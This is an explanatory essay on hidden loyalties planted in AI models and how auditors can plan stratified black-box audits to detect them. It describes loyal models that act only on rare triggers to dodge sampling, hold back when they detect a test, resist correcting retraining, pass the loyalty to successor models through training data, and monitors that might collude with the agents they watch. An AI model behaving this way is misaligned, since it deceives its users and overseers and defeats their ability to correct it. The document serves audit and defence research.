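# Can auditors foresee which situations a hidden AI loyalty would target?

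## What a hidden loyalty is, and why auditors must choose where to look

A hidden loyalty, also called a secret loyalty, is a disposition in an AI model to advance one particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the model's users, operators or auditors. That actor, the *principal*, may be a person, an organisation, a state, or whoever holds a certain office. Language models learn their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. As Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, poisoned training examples therefore leave no altered line of code for security tools to flag, only a model that behaves slightly differently. Auditors must spend much of their time observing how the model behaves, and in a *black-box audit*, where they see only its inputs and outputs, that behaviour is their only evidence.

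*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hidden loyalties from two related problems. In the first, a developer openly instructs its model to favour someone, for example in a published specification, so customers and regulators can object. Concealment removes that check. In the second, which researchers call emergent misalignment, a model becomes harmful through an accident of training. No particular actor stands to gain, so auditors have no specific beneficiary to test for. Some cases are borderline. The paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, and the person was Elon Musk. xAI described the behaviour as unintended, which would put it outside any definition that requires someone to have caused the loyalty on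 purpose, though it would have looked much the same to users either way.

A loyalty that affected every answer would be fairly easy to notice, which is why Banerjee and Aarne rank broad ideological bias as the least worrying kind of subversion. A loyalty is harder to notice if it has a narrow *activation condition*, meaning what must be true of a situation for the loyalty to affect the model's behaviour. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a model that stays helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges the user towards the North Korean government's view when the conversation turns to the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

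Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built hidden loyalties into small open models. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would help a particular politician, the principal, but only when the user already held extreme views of the relevant kind. By their statistical definition, a model has a hidden loyalty if outputs favouring the principal become measurably more likely than in the unmodified model, and only while the activation condition holds. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. With a different politician in the principal's place, it appeared in at most 1%.

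### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues sort hidden loyalties. *Activation breadth* runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to continuous assessment of each context by the model. *Action-space breadth* runs from one pre-specified action to whatever the model judges best for the principal.

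The dimensions can vary separately. A classic backdoor is narrow on both, since the model inserts a particular flaw into code when a particular string appears in the prompt. But a string can also trigger open-ended behaviour. Forethought's note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password that makes the model pursue a hidden goal with all its strategic skill. And a loyalty that activates widely may produce very few behaviours, for instance if the model recommends one brand whenever anybody asks for a recommendation.

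The activation dimension matters more for planning an audit because it determines how often the model's behaviour reveals the loyalty. Suppose a town's purchasing office uses an AI model to compare bids for road repairs, and the model secretly favours one paving company. If the loyalty is *password-triggered*, the model scores bids fairly unless a document contains an arbitrary sign that the attacker chose, such as a meaningless reference number in a footer. When the sign is present, the model ranks the paving company first. An auditor could check ten thousand bids without the number and find no favouritism, even if the paving company had submitted half of them.

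If the loyalty is *judgment-based*, no such sign exists. The model detects that the paving company is bidding, that the two leading bids are close and that nobody will recheck the scores, so it favors the company. A week later, the same model words the council's new tender rules to suit the company, without needing any instruction about tender rules.

Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) distinguishes the two by what the attacker has to specify. With a standard backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training. With a judgment-based loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, and the model works out when and how to pursue it, including whether acting now would be too risky. This makes auditing harder, because a model that detects a test is likely not to act during it. But auditors don't have to guess a trigger string, because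 the occasions for acting follow from what the principal wants, and auditors can reason about that too.

Many cases fall between a loyalty triggered by an arbitrary string and one the model pursues through its own strategy. Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, respond to a kind of user. It is less clear how close anyone has come to a loyalty that relies entirely on the model's judgment. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought this might soon change. Such estimates go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably still catch a secret loyalty, but by May Lamerton and Roger had models with narrow loyalties that such audits mostly missed.

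### The arithmetic of a random sample

The obvious way to audit without guessing anything is to draw transcripts at random from the model's ordinary work and read them. Whether this succeeds depends very heavily on how rare the relevant transcripts are. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that are consequential, in the sense that the activation condition holds, and let *n* be the number of transcripts the auditor draws. A single draw misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting at least one consequential transcript is

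1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one transcript in 100,000 is consequential and the auditor reads a random 10,000. The formula gives about a 9.5% chance that the sample contains at least one consequential transcript. Otherwise, even a perfectly attentive reader would find nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this as a 90.5% chance of a false all-clear. The table below applies the formula at several rates. The required sample sizes in its first four rows are Kaur's.

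| Consequential transcripts | Chance that a random 10,000 include at least one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63.2% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | about 30 million |

For the loyalties in the top rows, uniform sampling would give auditors affected conversations to examine. If the imagined Korean loyalty touched 1% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 100 affected conversations. Uniform sampling fails against loyalties that affect only rare decisions, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to prefer those.

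The same calculation can show which rates of disloyalty remain possible after an audit finds none. If the auditor has read *n* random transcripts and found no disloyal act, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives the highest rate still possible at 95% confidence. For small *p* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 transcripts the limit is 0.03%, so a model that makes a million decisions a day could act for its principal 300 times a day and still be consistent with the audit.

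A clean result at this scale should barely change an auditor's estimate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty it acts on once in 100,000 transcripts. Finding no sign of it in 10,000 transcripts should lower that estimate only to about 9.1%.

Actual audits would do worse than the formula predicts. Meeting the activation condition does not guarantee the behaviour, and with the 70% activation rate of Lamerton and Roger's models, the 9.5% drops to about 6.8%. Whoever reads the output must also recognise the favouritism, and one bid marked down by a point looks like a judgment call. Kwon notes that checking a suspected backdoor trigger takes a single run of the model, whereas confirming a loyalty takes tests across many contexts to tell systematic favouritism from noise. Test prompts that share a template also provide less information than the same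 number of independent prompts. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, 10,000 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

Volume helps up to a point. Automated graders can read far more than people can, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to predict how often new models would misbehave. In a sample that large, a one-in-100,000 event should appear around 13 times. But they warn that a catastrophic failure which occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. (The formula gives 9.5% again, since *n* times *p* is the same.)

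In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to produce a bad output. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and project that trend to up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They report success on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. This method would probably miss a password-triggered loyalty, because without the password the model may be no more likely to misbehave than one without the loyalty.

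Sampling the important situations more heavily, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures, would improve the odds. If all the consequential transcripts belong to one class of situation that makes up a thousandth of the traffic, the rate inside that class is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, so 299 draws from it give the same chance of finding one as 299,572 draws from all traffic. But auditors have to choose the class before the audit begins. If they choose the wrong one, the extra draws go to situations in which the loyalty never acts, and the audit may do worse than random sampling.

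### What there is to foresee

An auditor might foresee a hidden loyalty's *field of activity* (the kind of work in which it acts, such as policy analysis or software), its *beneficiary* (the principal), or its exact activation condition. An auditor who gets one of these right may still get the others wrong.

AuditBench is a collection of test models with deliberately planted hidden traits. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), one of its models "subtly favours Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis". An auditor would miss this trait by testing policy analysis only for favour towards China, or by suspecting Russia but testing only code the model writes. An auditor who guessed both the country and the type of task would have little left to find. The trait as documented has no further condition, so a policy question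 in which Russia has a stake should be enough to trigger it.

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a scenario in which Chinese intelligence subverts a coding agent so that it plants subtle bugs in American software. The field (coding) and the beneficiary (China) are among the first an American auditor would think of. The activation condition might be a naming style peculiar to federal contractors, which a patient auditor could perhaps guess. But it might equally be a random string that insiders slip into the files of target companies, which an auditor could not work out by thinking about Chinese interests.

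So auditors can often guess the beneficiary even when they can't guess the exact condition. Knowing the beneficiary may also be more useful. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did somewhat better once they had the principal's name, but no better when they had only the activation condition.

Writers on the subject take three positions, and some hold more than one. The first is that auditors can list the likely targets from a *threat model* (a stated account of who might attack, with what access and for what gain), because few actors could plant a loyalty and their interests suggest which situations are worth testing. The second is that trigger situations have no usable limit, because an attacker can choose any string, event or combination of cues, including one that avoids whatever the auditors are known to test. The third is that audits should put a bound on what nobody foresaw and limit the harm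 it can do, rather than depend on a complete list.

Kwon's post supports both of the first two. Kwon calls the set of plausible principals "finite and potentially enumerable", describes the space of possible backdoor triggers as vast, and concedes in a footnote that an arbitrary password may defeat detection. These claims are consistent because the list covers who might benefit, while the triggers are the conditions that activate the backdoor. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from mixing up these two questions, but not all of it, since a list of beneficiaries can also have gaps.

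The case for doing without a complete list draws on more general work. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) assume that developers may be unable to anticipate every failure before release, and calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use because certainty about their integrity may never be achieved. A bound like that of Li and colleagues has a weakness against hidden loyalties, because it limits how often something unforeseen happens and a loyalty may need to act only once.

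## The case that the likely targets can be listed

Even a secret loyalty that acts only once has to serve someone, and has to act on an occasion that matters to them. Auditors can reason from both facts. Joe Kwon uses the first in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. He argues that auditors can ask whether a model is loyal to a particular government, or to its own developer, because there are only so many governments and developers. Dave Banerjee uses the second in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026). He expects secret loyalties to need "fairly specific and predictable types of misbehavior", which sufficiently realistic tests could bring out. He argues that auditors can "just enumerate and test" for a secret loyalty, whereas other hidden goals might take any form.

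The claim that auditors can list the principals is better supported than the claim that they can work out the situations from that list. The second step is harder, and Kwon does not claim that auditors can do it in general.

### Few actors have both the motive and the access

Kwon names nation-states, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and particular AI companies as candidates, and calls the list large. Banerjee calls his own list small. He counts perhaps 25 high-priority principals, and 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones if the list includes all the technical insiders at frontier AI companies who have access to training infrastructure.

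He shows no calculation for either figure. The 25 cover senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the chief executives and other senior leaders of AI companies. Four rival states, the United States, just three allies and five companies would make 13 institutions, with about two names for each, so the figure seems to include only the people at the very top. The larger range is presumably a guess at how many employees can reach the training systems. Auditors should read both figures as orders of magnitude, but they are still useful, because a team could write a separate set of tests for each of 25 principals but would have to automate the work for 2,000.

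The list of likely targets is fairly short because few attackers would both want to implant a loyalty and be able to. Banerjee and Aarne assess possible attackers on motive, skill, resources and access. They think states are the most likely to try because they have strategic reasons, large budgets and a record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely, and single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. Terrorist organisations have a motive but would probably manage only crude attacks. Criminal gangs are unlikely attackers because ransomware or stealing a model pays better for less effort.

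Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) ranks attackers differently. It puts the leaders of AI projects first, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries, especially where loyal AI systems have replaced employees who might have objected. This ranking matters to an auditor who has time to consider only a few principals. It is also awkward, because auditors often work at the invitation of the companies whose leaders are near the top.

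The lists also differ in whom they include. Kwon's post includes major corporations in general, where Banerjee's includes only the people who run or work at AI companies. Kwon's post and *AI Integrity* also include terrorist organisations, which Banerjee's post does not list among its principals. Even Kwon and Banerjee, who have written a paper on secret loyalties together, differ in their lists, so the set of plausible principals may be finite but is not settled.

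Probably few people have the access needed to implant a judgment-based loyalty, but a good many might manage a simple trigger. Anyone can put text on public websites in the hope that it ends up in a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite the security researcher Pliny the Liberator, who worked alone and planted text in public code repositories that later let users get round the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. But an outsider can't control which texts survive the developer's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty. The later stages of training mostly use private data, which only insiders can reach.

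The person with access may not be the one the hidden loyalty serves. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer, the engineer could use their access to make a model loyal to the service. An auditor who worked only from the staff directory would test for loyalty to the engineer and miss the loyalty to the service.

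### What makes a loyalty worth implanting

Attackers also need a reason to go to the trouble. Suppose that implanting a loyalty costs the attacker *C*, counting the risk of getting caught in the attempt, and that the model then acts *N* times. Each act gains the principal *g* and has a small probability *d* of exposing the loyalty, which would cost the principal *L*. Roughly, the attack pays only if

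*N*(*g* − *dL*) > *C*

Suppose *C* is $10 million and exposure is so unlikely that *dL* hardly matters. A loyalty that acts ten times then has to gain more than $1 million each time, while one that acts a million times needs to gain only a little over $10 each time.

A hidden loyalty that acts rarely enough to escape random sampling has to act where a single decision is worth a lot to someone, which helps auditors list its likely targets.

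The argument weakens as *C* falls. Banerjee thinks implanting a secret loyalty will probably be too hard for an individual researcher without a lot of help from AI, but he expects attackers to get that help by directing an automated AI researcher. If implanting becomes easier, smaller gains will justify it and the list of worthwhile targets will grow.

Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because they judge that the technical effort outweighs the payoff, a reason that would also weaken if attacks became easier. They describe one scheme that might be profitable, in which an attacker biases a model that financial institutions consult about particular securities, then trades on the price movement. They consider it unattractive because regulators watch for unusual trading and nobody can be sure how much a model's advice will move a market. Regulators' monitoring would remain an obstacle however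 easy the attack became.

For now, researchers worry mostly about kinds of work in which one act, or a short series of acts, could be worth a great deal.

| Kind of work | What a loyal model could do | Who would gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Fail to engage targets that carry a particular visual marker | A hostile military | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Intelligence analysis | Understate a rival's capabilities | The rival state | Banerjee and Aarne |
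| Policy advice | Slant briefings for officials | A foreign government | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Writing software | Plant subtle vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure | An intelligence service | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Political persuasion | Run influence operations on policy and public debate | An AI company executive | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Developing military AI | Build systems that would later support a coup | The head of an AI project | Forethought |
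| Training new models | Pass the loyalty on | Any principal with long-term aims | Kwon |

Several of these are already ordinary uses of AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that models serve military personnel on classified networks, support operational targeting and run parts of the scientific work at national laboratories.

The agenda treats procurement as a defence and advises governments to buy AI from several vendors. Banerjee similarly suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. But by the reasoning behind the table, purchasing decisions are also a target. A large defence contract is a single decision worth a great deal to one bidder, and a company that wanted the contract would gain little from a model that slanted intelligence reports.

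The kind of work alone is too broad a category to give auditors a short list of targets. Writing software, for example, is a large part of what AI models do, and almost none of it would interest an intelligence service. Auditors also have to consider the stakes, and test the login code of a bank or a power company rather than code in general.

### Training the next model

The most specific prediction is that a hidden loyalty would target the development of new models. Kwon assumes an attacker who wants AI to win lasting power for someone. Such an attacker would most plausibly implant the loyalty before any model is capable enough to seize that power, and developers will probably have replaced the compromised model by the time the stakes are highest. The loyalty therefore has to pass to the model's successors, which it can do only if the model influences the process that produces them. Kwon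 calls this a chokepoint and lists four routes: the training data, decisions about the new model's design and development, direct changes to its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and the written instructions or reward processes that shape its behaviour.

This prediction holds whoever the principal is, unlike the list of principals. A model loyal to a president and a model loyal to an engineer whom nobody suspects would both have to interfere with the same process. Kwon suggests learning what interference looks like by giving models with artificial loyalties access to a simulated training pipeline. Auditors could then check whether a model takes an unusual interest in the choice of training data, tries to steer development, or resists changes to its own goals.

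Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a loyal model's best strategy would be. He thinks it would behave well for a long time, pass its loyalty on, and act for its principal only when it had real leverage. He adds that the loyalty must first survive the rest of the model's training. If an attacker implants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, three months of legitimate training could erase it unless the model also learns to resist correction. Auditors can therefore also test how the model behaves when it believes further training is about to change it. An attacker who implanted the loyalty at the very end of training could skip teaching the model to resist correction, although developers keep updating their models after release.

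The development process is a single place to watch, but it is no longer small. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. AI led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. At the leading companies, agents also generate and filter training data and supply reward signals for new models, so they already work inside two of the routes Kwon lists.

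People see very little of this work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week. If a model with a hidden loyalty tampered with training data in one transcript in 10 million, it would do so five to ten times a week. A person would normally see an instance only if a monitor flagged it and automated filtering then selected it as one of the 50.

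The monitors are AI models too. Pistillo and colleagues warn that they may share blind spots, or even collude, with the agents they watch. Kwon points out that a loyalty that has already spread may have reached the monitors.

Auditors can narrow the search by concentrating on a few large decisions. Pistillo and colleagues' examples include whether to approve a costly training run, which saved version of a model to build on, and whether to relax the oversight of agents. People still make the most consequential of these decisions, but they increasingly rely on work that AI has done. A model that gave slanted advice on one of them could affect everything that followed. However, this approach could miss a model that tampers with training data during routine work, where no one makes a formal decision.

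Kwon allows one exception to the chokepoint. An extremely capable model with a lot of autonomy might act decisively for its principal without needing a successor. Kwon sets this case aside because attackers will probably implant the first dangerous loyalties before models reach that level. That simplification was reasonable for the earliest attacks, but it becomes less safe with each generation of models.

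An attacker who keeps access to the training systems could also avoid the chokepoint by implanting the loyalty afresh in every new model, so that no model has to interfere with its successor. Banerjee expects executives' jobs to be among the last that AI takes over, which would leave them well placed to do this. Many principals also don't need a lasting loyalty. The paving company in the earlier example wants this year's contracts, and a spy can use a vulnerability in a bank's software long after the model that wrote it is retired. The chokepoint argument is therefore strong for loyalties meant to secure lasting power, but much weaker for commercial favouritism or espionage.

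### Goals that a person could want

The likely targets may also be easier to list for a hidden loyalty than for a hidden goal that arises by accident in training. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about models that conceal their goals so as to pursue them later, distinguishes where a goal comes from and what it is. A goal that emerges by accident could be "pretty much anything", such as making paperclips or staples. If someone implants a loyalty on purpose, the candidates for its principal, the person or group the model serves, are mostly people who work at AI companies, hold government office or belong to the supply chain. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise treats the existence of a specific principal as something defenders can use.

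Loyalty to a person also limits what the model can do. A model loyal to a chief executive has to keep the executive alive and able to want things, and has to preserve the family, company and wider world that the executive cares about, whereas a model whose goal is to make paperclips could in principle kill everyone to do so. The loyal model would also tend to avoid acts that the executive would condemn. Because the executive is an ally with money and authority, the model's most useful move may be to suggest something the executive can do. An auditor can therefore start with the principal's actual position and ask what help would be valuable to someone in it.

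The essay identifies contact between a model and its principal as another likely occasion. A loyal model may need to hear from its principal to keep up with the principal's changing interests, or to know whose orders to follow. It would then need some way to recognise the principal, perhaps a password, a question that only the principal could answer, or a familiar writing style. Auditors could pose as the principal and watch how the model responds. Crude impersonation probably wouldn't work, because a competent attacker would have trained the model to ignore it. Some loyalties also don't need such contact, since a model can favour a well-known politician using only what it learned in training.

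An auditor who knows what a human wants may still not know what the model will do about it. The essay discusses at length how unclear "the principal's interests" are as a goal. The model might follow the principal's instructions or promote the principal's values, either as they are now or as they would be after more thought. Each reading could lead it to act in different situations. A model loyal to a government minister might help the minister's bill through parliament, or it might quietly work to defeat the bill because passing it would lose the minister the next election. An auditor who tested only for help with the bill would miss a model that worked against it.

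The contrast between deliberate and accidental goals also has exceptions, because loyalties can arise by accident, as xAI's account of Grok 4 suggests. According to the essay, this could happen fairly easily, since loyalty to its maker may be a simple goal for a model to acquire if it knows who made it. These cases only slightly weaken the argument for a list, because any sensible list would include the model's own developer.

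Deliberately implanted ideologies are more of a problem, because they may have no principal to name. The essay argues that they are unlikely, since few people are both committed to a deeply unpopular ideology and able to subvert a training process, whereas most employees of AI companies have some self-interest. That seems plausible, though nobody has counted the people in either group.

An attacker may also fail to implant the intended goal. Banerjee imagines an attempt to make a model serve Kim Jong Un that instead makes it sympathetic to authoritarian governments in general. A loyalty that spread this way would be easier to notice, but he sees little evidence that attackers will fail like this. In recent experiments, including those of Lamerton and Roger, the loyalties worked as the researchers intended and did not affect other behaviour.

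Auditors can list likely targets because someone chose the goal, but this also creates the most serious difficulty. Accidental training failures don't depend on what auditors test, whereas an attacker can find out which tests they use. The essay on schemer motivations warns that the attacker could then keep adjusting the model until it passes. The list is therefore most useful to auditors if attackers don't have it.

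### From a list of principals to a list of situations

An auditor could have an excellent list of principals and still not know which situations to test. Lamerton and Roger's models served a politician, a principal anyone would list, but they did so in ordinary conversations with users who already held extreme views. An auditor who reasoned from the politician's interests might have tested speechwriting, polling or policy advice first. Kwon concedes that a loyal model can advance someone's interests in "countless unpredictable ways", and recommends watching the training of successors partly because the other opportunities are so diffuse.

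Password triggers weaken the case further, as Kwon also accepts. A simulated training pipeline, for instance, would reveal nothing unless it contained the password. Kwon notes that audits during deployment help here. The attacker has to supply the password for the loyalty to have any effect, and from then on auditors can observe the model's interference. So for password-triggered loyalties, the chokepoint is more useful to people who monitor real development work than to people who test a model before its release.

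Even without passwords, the list of things to test grows quickly. With ten kinds of work, 25 principals make 250 combinations, and 500 to 2,000 principals make between 5,000 and 20,000. Each combination covers many situations. For example, policy analysis that might favour Russia could concern sanctions, gas pipelines, Arctic shipping or the war in Ukraine, and a loyalty might affect only one of them. Since Kwon expects each check for loyalty to require far more resources than trying out a suspected trigger, auditors could not test all combinations equally thoroughly.

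## How a threat model becomes a stratified audit

Auditors who can't test every combination of principal and situation equally thoroughly have to decide how many tests to run on each. Survey statisticians face a similar problem and often solve it with *stratified sampling*, in which they divide a population into subsets, called strata, and draw an independent sample from each (Statistics Canada, *Sample design*).

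Sample sizes don't have to be proportional to the sizes of the strata. A pollster who wants to know what islanders think may interview far more of them than a proportional sample would include. To get an accurate average from a fixed number of interviews, the pollster can use a rule Jerzy Neyman developed in 1934, which makes each sample proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by how much its members' answers vary.

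An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty is trying to see at least one disloyal act, if the model would commit any, rather than to estimate an average. How often a situation comes up therefore matters much less than what a principal could gain from it. An energy ministry might choose a gas supplier once in ten years and answer letters from the public every day, but its auditors could still sensibly test the supplier choice a hundred times and the letters five times.

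Auditors may need to confirm only one act of secret loyalty. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argues that a company that identifies the attacker behind a loyalty can lock that person out and retrain the model with much more confidence. He concedes that this works less well against foreign intelligence services, which are hard to shut out permanently.

Testing a rare situation many times can take a lot of work if auditors have to find real examples of it. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on the reliability of data releases, simulates an audit in which the group of interest makes up 2% of the records, so an auditor who wanted 500 records from that group might have to screen about 25,000. Auditors of AI models can often skip the screening by writing the rare situation themselves, but they then have to make it realistic enough that the model doesn't detect a test.

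### Crossing principals with situations

Suppose the energy ministry wants an AI model to brief officials, score bids and review software, and first hires auditors to check it for a hidden loyalty. The auditors begin by listing the principals the model might secretly serve and ranking the attackers who might have planted the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider each attacker's motive, skill, resources and access, as well as the consequences of getting caught, which can change the ranking. A state risks sanctions and diplomatic trouble, whereas an insider risks prosecution, so an insider acting alone would probably want a bigger prize. The auditors also ask whom each attacker might be working for. They settle on 25 principals, including a gas-exporting state, the energy minister and the chief executive of the company that made the model.

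Next, the auditors list situations in which these principals could gain something. The ministry plans to give the model ten kinds of work, and the auditors split each into four situations. For tenders, these are scoring bids, drafting the award criteria, answering bidders' questions and assessing losing bidders' complaints. Crossing 25 principals with 40 situations gives 1,000 cells. Each cell is a *stratum*, a defined class of situations from which the auditors draw a separate sample. Some cells matter much less than others. For example, the minister would gain little from a flaw in a pipeline's control software, though the exporting state might gain a lot.

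One cell pairs the exporting state with briefings on future gas supply. For this cell, the auditors write 20 tasks in which the model must compare a pipeline contract with a new import terminal. They vary the prices, dates and wording so that the tasks are not near-copies. A run counts against the model if the briefing favours the pipeline more than the figures justify.

The lean may have nothing to do with the exporting state. To check, the auditors add *matched controls*, which repeat the test and change only the named beneficiary. The pipeline now starts in a different country, but the price, volume and terms stay the same. A model with a general bias towards pipelines will lean the same way in both versions.

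Auditors need controls because a model without any loyalty can look loyal. When Lamerton and Roger had an automated auditor try extreme prompts on an unmodified version of their smallest model, it looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations, compared with eight for the version they had made loyal. An auditor who saw only the first result, and had no results for another politician's name to compare it with, might have reported a loyalty that did not exist.

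Several controls are better than one, because a model may have good reasons to treat two real exporters differently, such as sanctions or a history of cutting off supplies. A model that favours one exporter over four others is more suspicious than a model that is harsh on one of the five. But controls that resemble the principal too closely can hide a loyalty. One of Lamerton and Roger's models had learned a less precise loyalty than the rest and appeared to act for other politicians in up to 19 of 100 conversations, mostly ones similar in type to its principal. Comparing the principal only with those politicians would have made the model look more even-handed than it was.

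The auditors also reserve some of their runs for a *catch-all stratum*, which covers situations that fit none of the listed strata.

### The price of testing every cell

Lamerton and Roger describe the exhaustive version of this audit, in which auditors test every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition and compare how often the behaviour appears. In their example, each combination needs 20 conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, plus the grading. The table applies that figure to the ministry's 40 situations, first with the 25 high-priority principals on Banerjee's list and then with the upper end of his longer list.

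| Principals | Cells | Runs, at 20 per cell | Runs with four controls per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 8 million |

Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search "computationally prohibitive" even for a moderately broad set of candidates. That seems too strong for the top row, at least if the auditors have a large AI company's resources. If a run cost a dollar, the top row would cost $20,000, or $100,000 with controls, which is not much for a model that governments will rely on. The bottom row would cost up to $8 million for each version of the model. A run could cost far more than a dollar if the model works for hours as an agent, and then even the top row might be too expensive.

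Twenty runs per cell may also be too few. If the model shows the loyal behaviour in 40% of the runs in a cell, the behaviour will appear at least once in 20 independent runs with probability 1 − 0.6^20, or more than 99.99%. If the model shows it in only 3% of runs, that probability falls to 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Auditors would need 99 runs per cell to raise it to 95%, or 99,000 runs across 1,000 cells, not counting controls.

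A strong loyalty can produce a rate as low as 3% if the cell is too broad. For example, if the loyalty triggers the behaviour in 70% of tasks that meet its activation condition, but only one task in 20 within the cell meets that condition, the behaviour will appear in 3.5% of runs.

Auditors can get by with fewer runs in two ways. If two gas exporters are both on the list, the test for one can serve as a control for the other. Auditors can also pool each principal's results across situations. If the loyalty to the exporting state appears at a 3% rate in five of the 40 situations, the audit's 100 runs in those five have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Pooling helps most with loyalties that act in many kinds of work, and it doesn't help with a loyalty confined to one cell.

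In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon suggests using general checks for anomalies, such as unusual internal activity or unexpected capabilities, to decide which models to test for loyalty to particular principals. This would save many runs on clean models, but it only works if the general checks flag models with a hidden loyalty. Auditors with only black-box access also can't check internal activity.

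Lamerton and Roger themselves propose ranking the candidate combinations by threat model and pruning the list of activation conditions. They mention two ways to prune, semantic similarity and "behavioural fingerprints", but test neither. Using semantic similarity, auditors could presumably treat situations with nearly the same meaning as one, so that a single set of tests covers briefings on gas supply and briefings on gas imports. To use behavioural fingerprints, they might start from oddities in the model's behaviour and look for conditions that would explain them. Pruning by meaning is risky because Lamerton and Roger's own models distinguished between conversations that looked much alike.

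### Allotting runs by stakes and plausibility

Ranking the cells doesn't settle how many runs each should get. A cell that is ten times as important does not need ten times as many, because repeated runs in the same cell bring diminishing returns. Let *w* be the weight of a cell, meaning the probability that the loyalty's target lies there multiplied by the harm if it does. Let *r* be the chance that a single run in the right cell shows the behaviour. After *n* runs in a cell, the next run adds

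*w* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^*n*

to the harm that the audit can expect to catch. The auditors have spent their budget well when moving a run from one cell to another would gain them nothing. If *r* and the cost of a run are the same everywhere, this means that any two cells that get tests should satisfy

*n*₁ − *n*₂ = ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) ÷ −ln(1 − *r*)

A tenfold difference in weight justifies a fixed number of extra runs, which depends on how often the behaviour appears. If it appears in 40% of runs, the heavier cell should get only four or five more runs than the lighter one. If it appears in 3%, the heavier cell should get about 76 more, so ranking the cells matters most when the loyalty rarely shows.

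The ministry's auditors could divide 20,000 runs as follows. For simplicity, the stakes are the same in all cells, so the ranking depends only on plausibility.

| Group of cells | Cells | Runs per cell | Total runs | Chance the target is here, if it is on the list | Chance of catching a 3% rate in the right cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 60% | 95% |
| Medium priority | 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 30% | 46% |
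| Low priority | 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 10% | 14% |
| Catch-all | – | – | 1,000 | – | – |

If the target is somewhere on the list, this audit has about a 72% chance of catching a loyalty that appears at a 3% rate. Spreading the same 19,000 runs evenly over the listed cells would give a 44% chance. But if the auditors have the ranking backwards, with 60% of the probability in the low-priority group and 10% in the high-priority group, their chance falls to 32%, which is worse than with the even spread.

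Applying the formula strictly would give the low-priority cells no tests and raise the 72% to about 75%. The gain is small for leaving 600 cells untested, and the auditors would get it only if their plausibility estimates were right.

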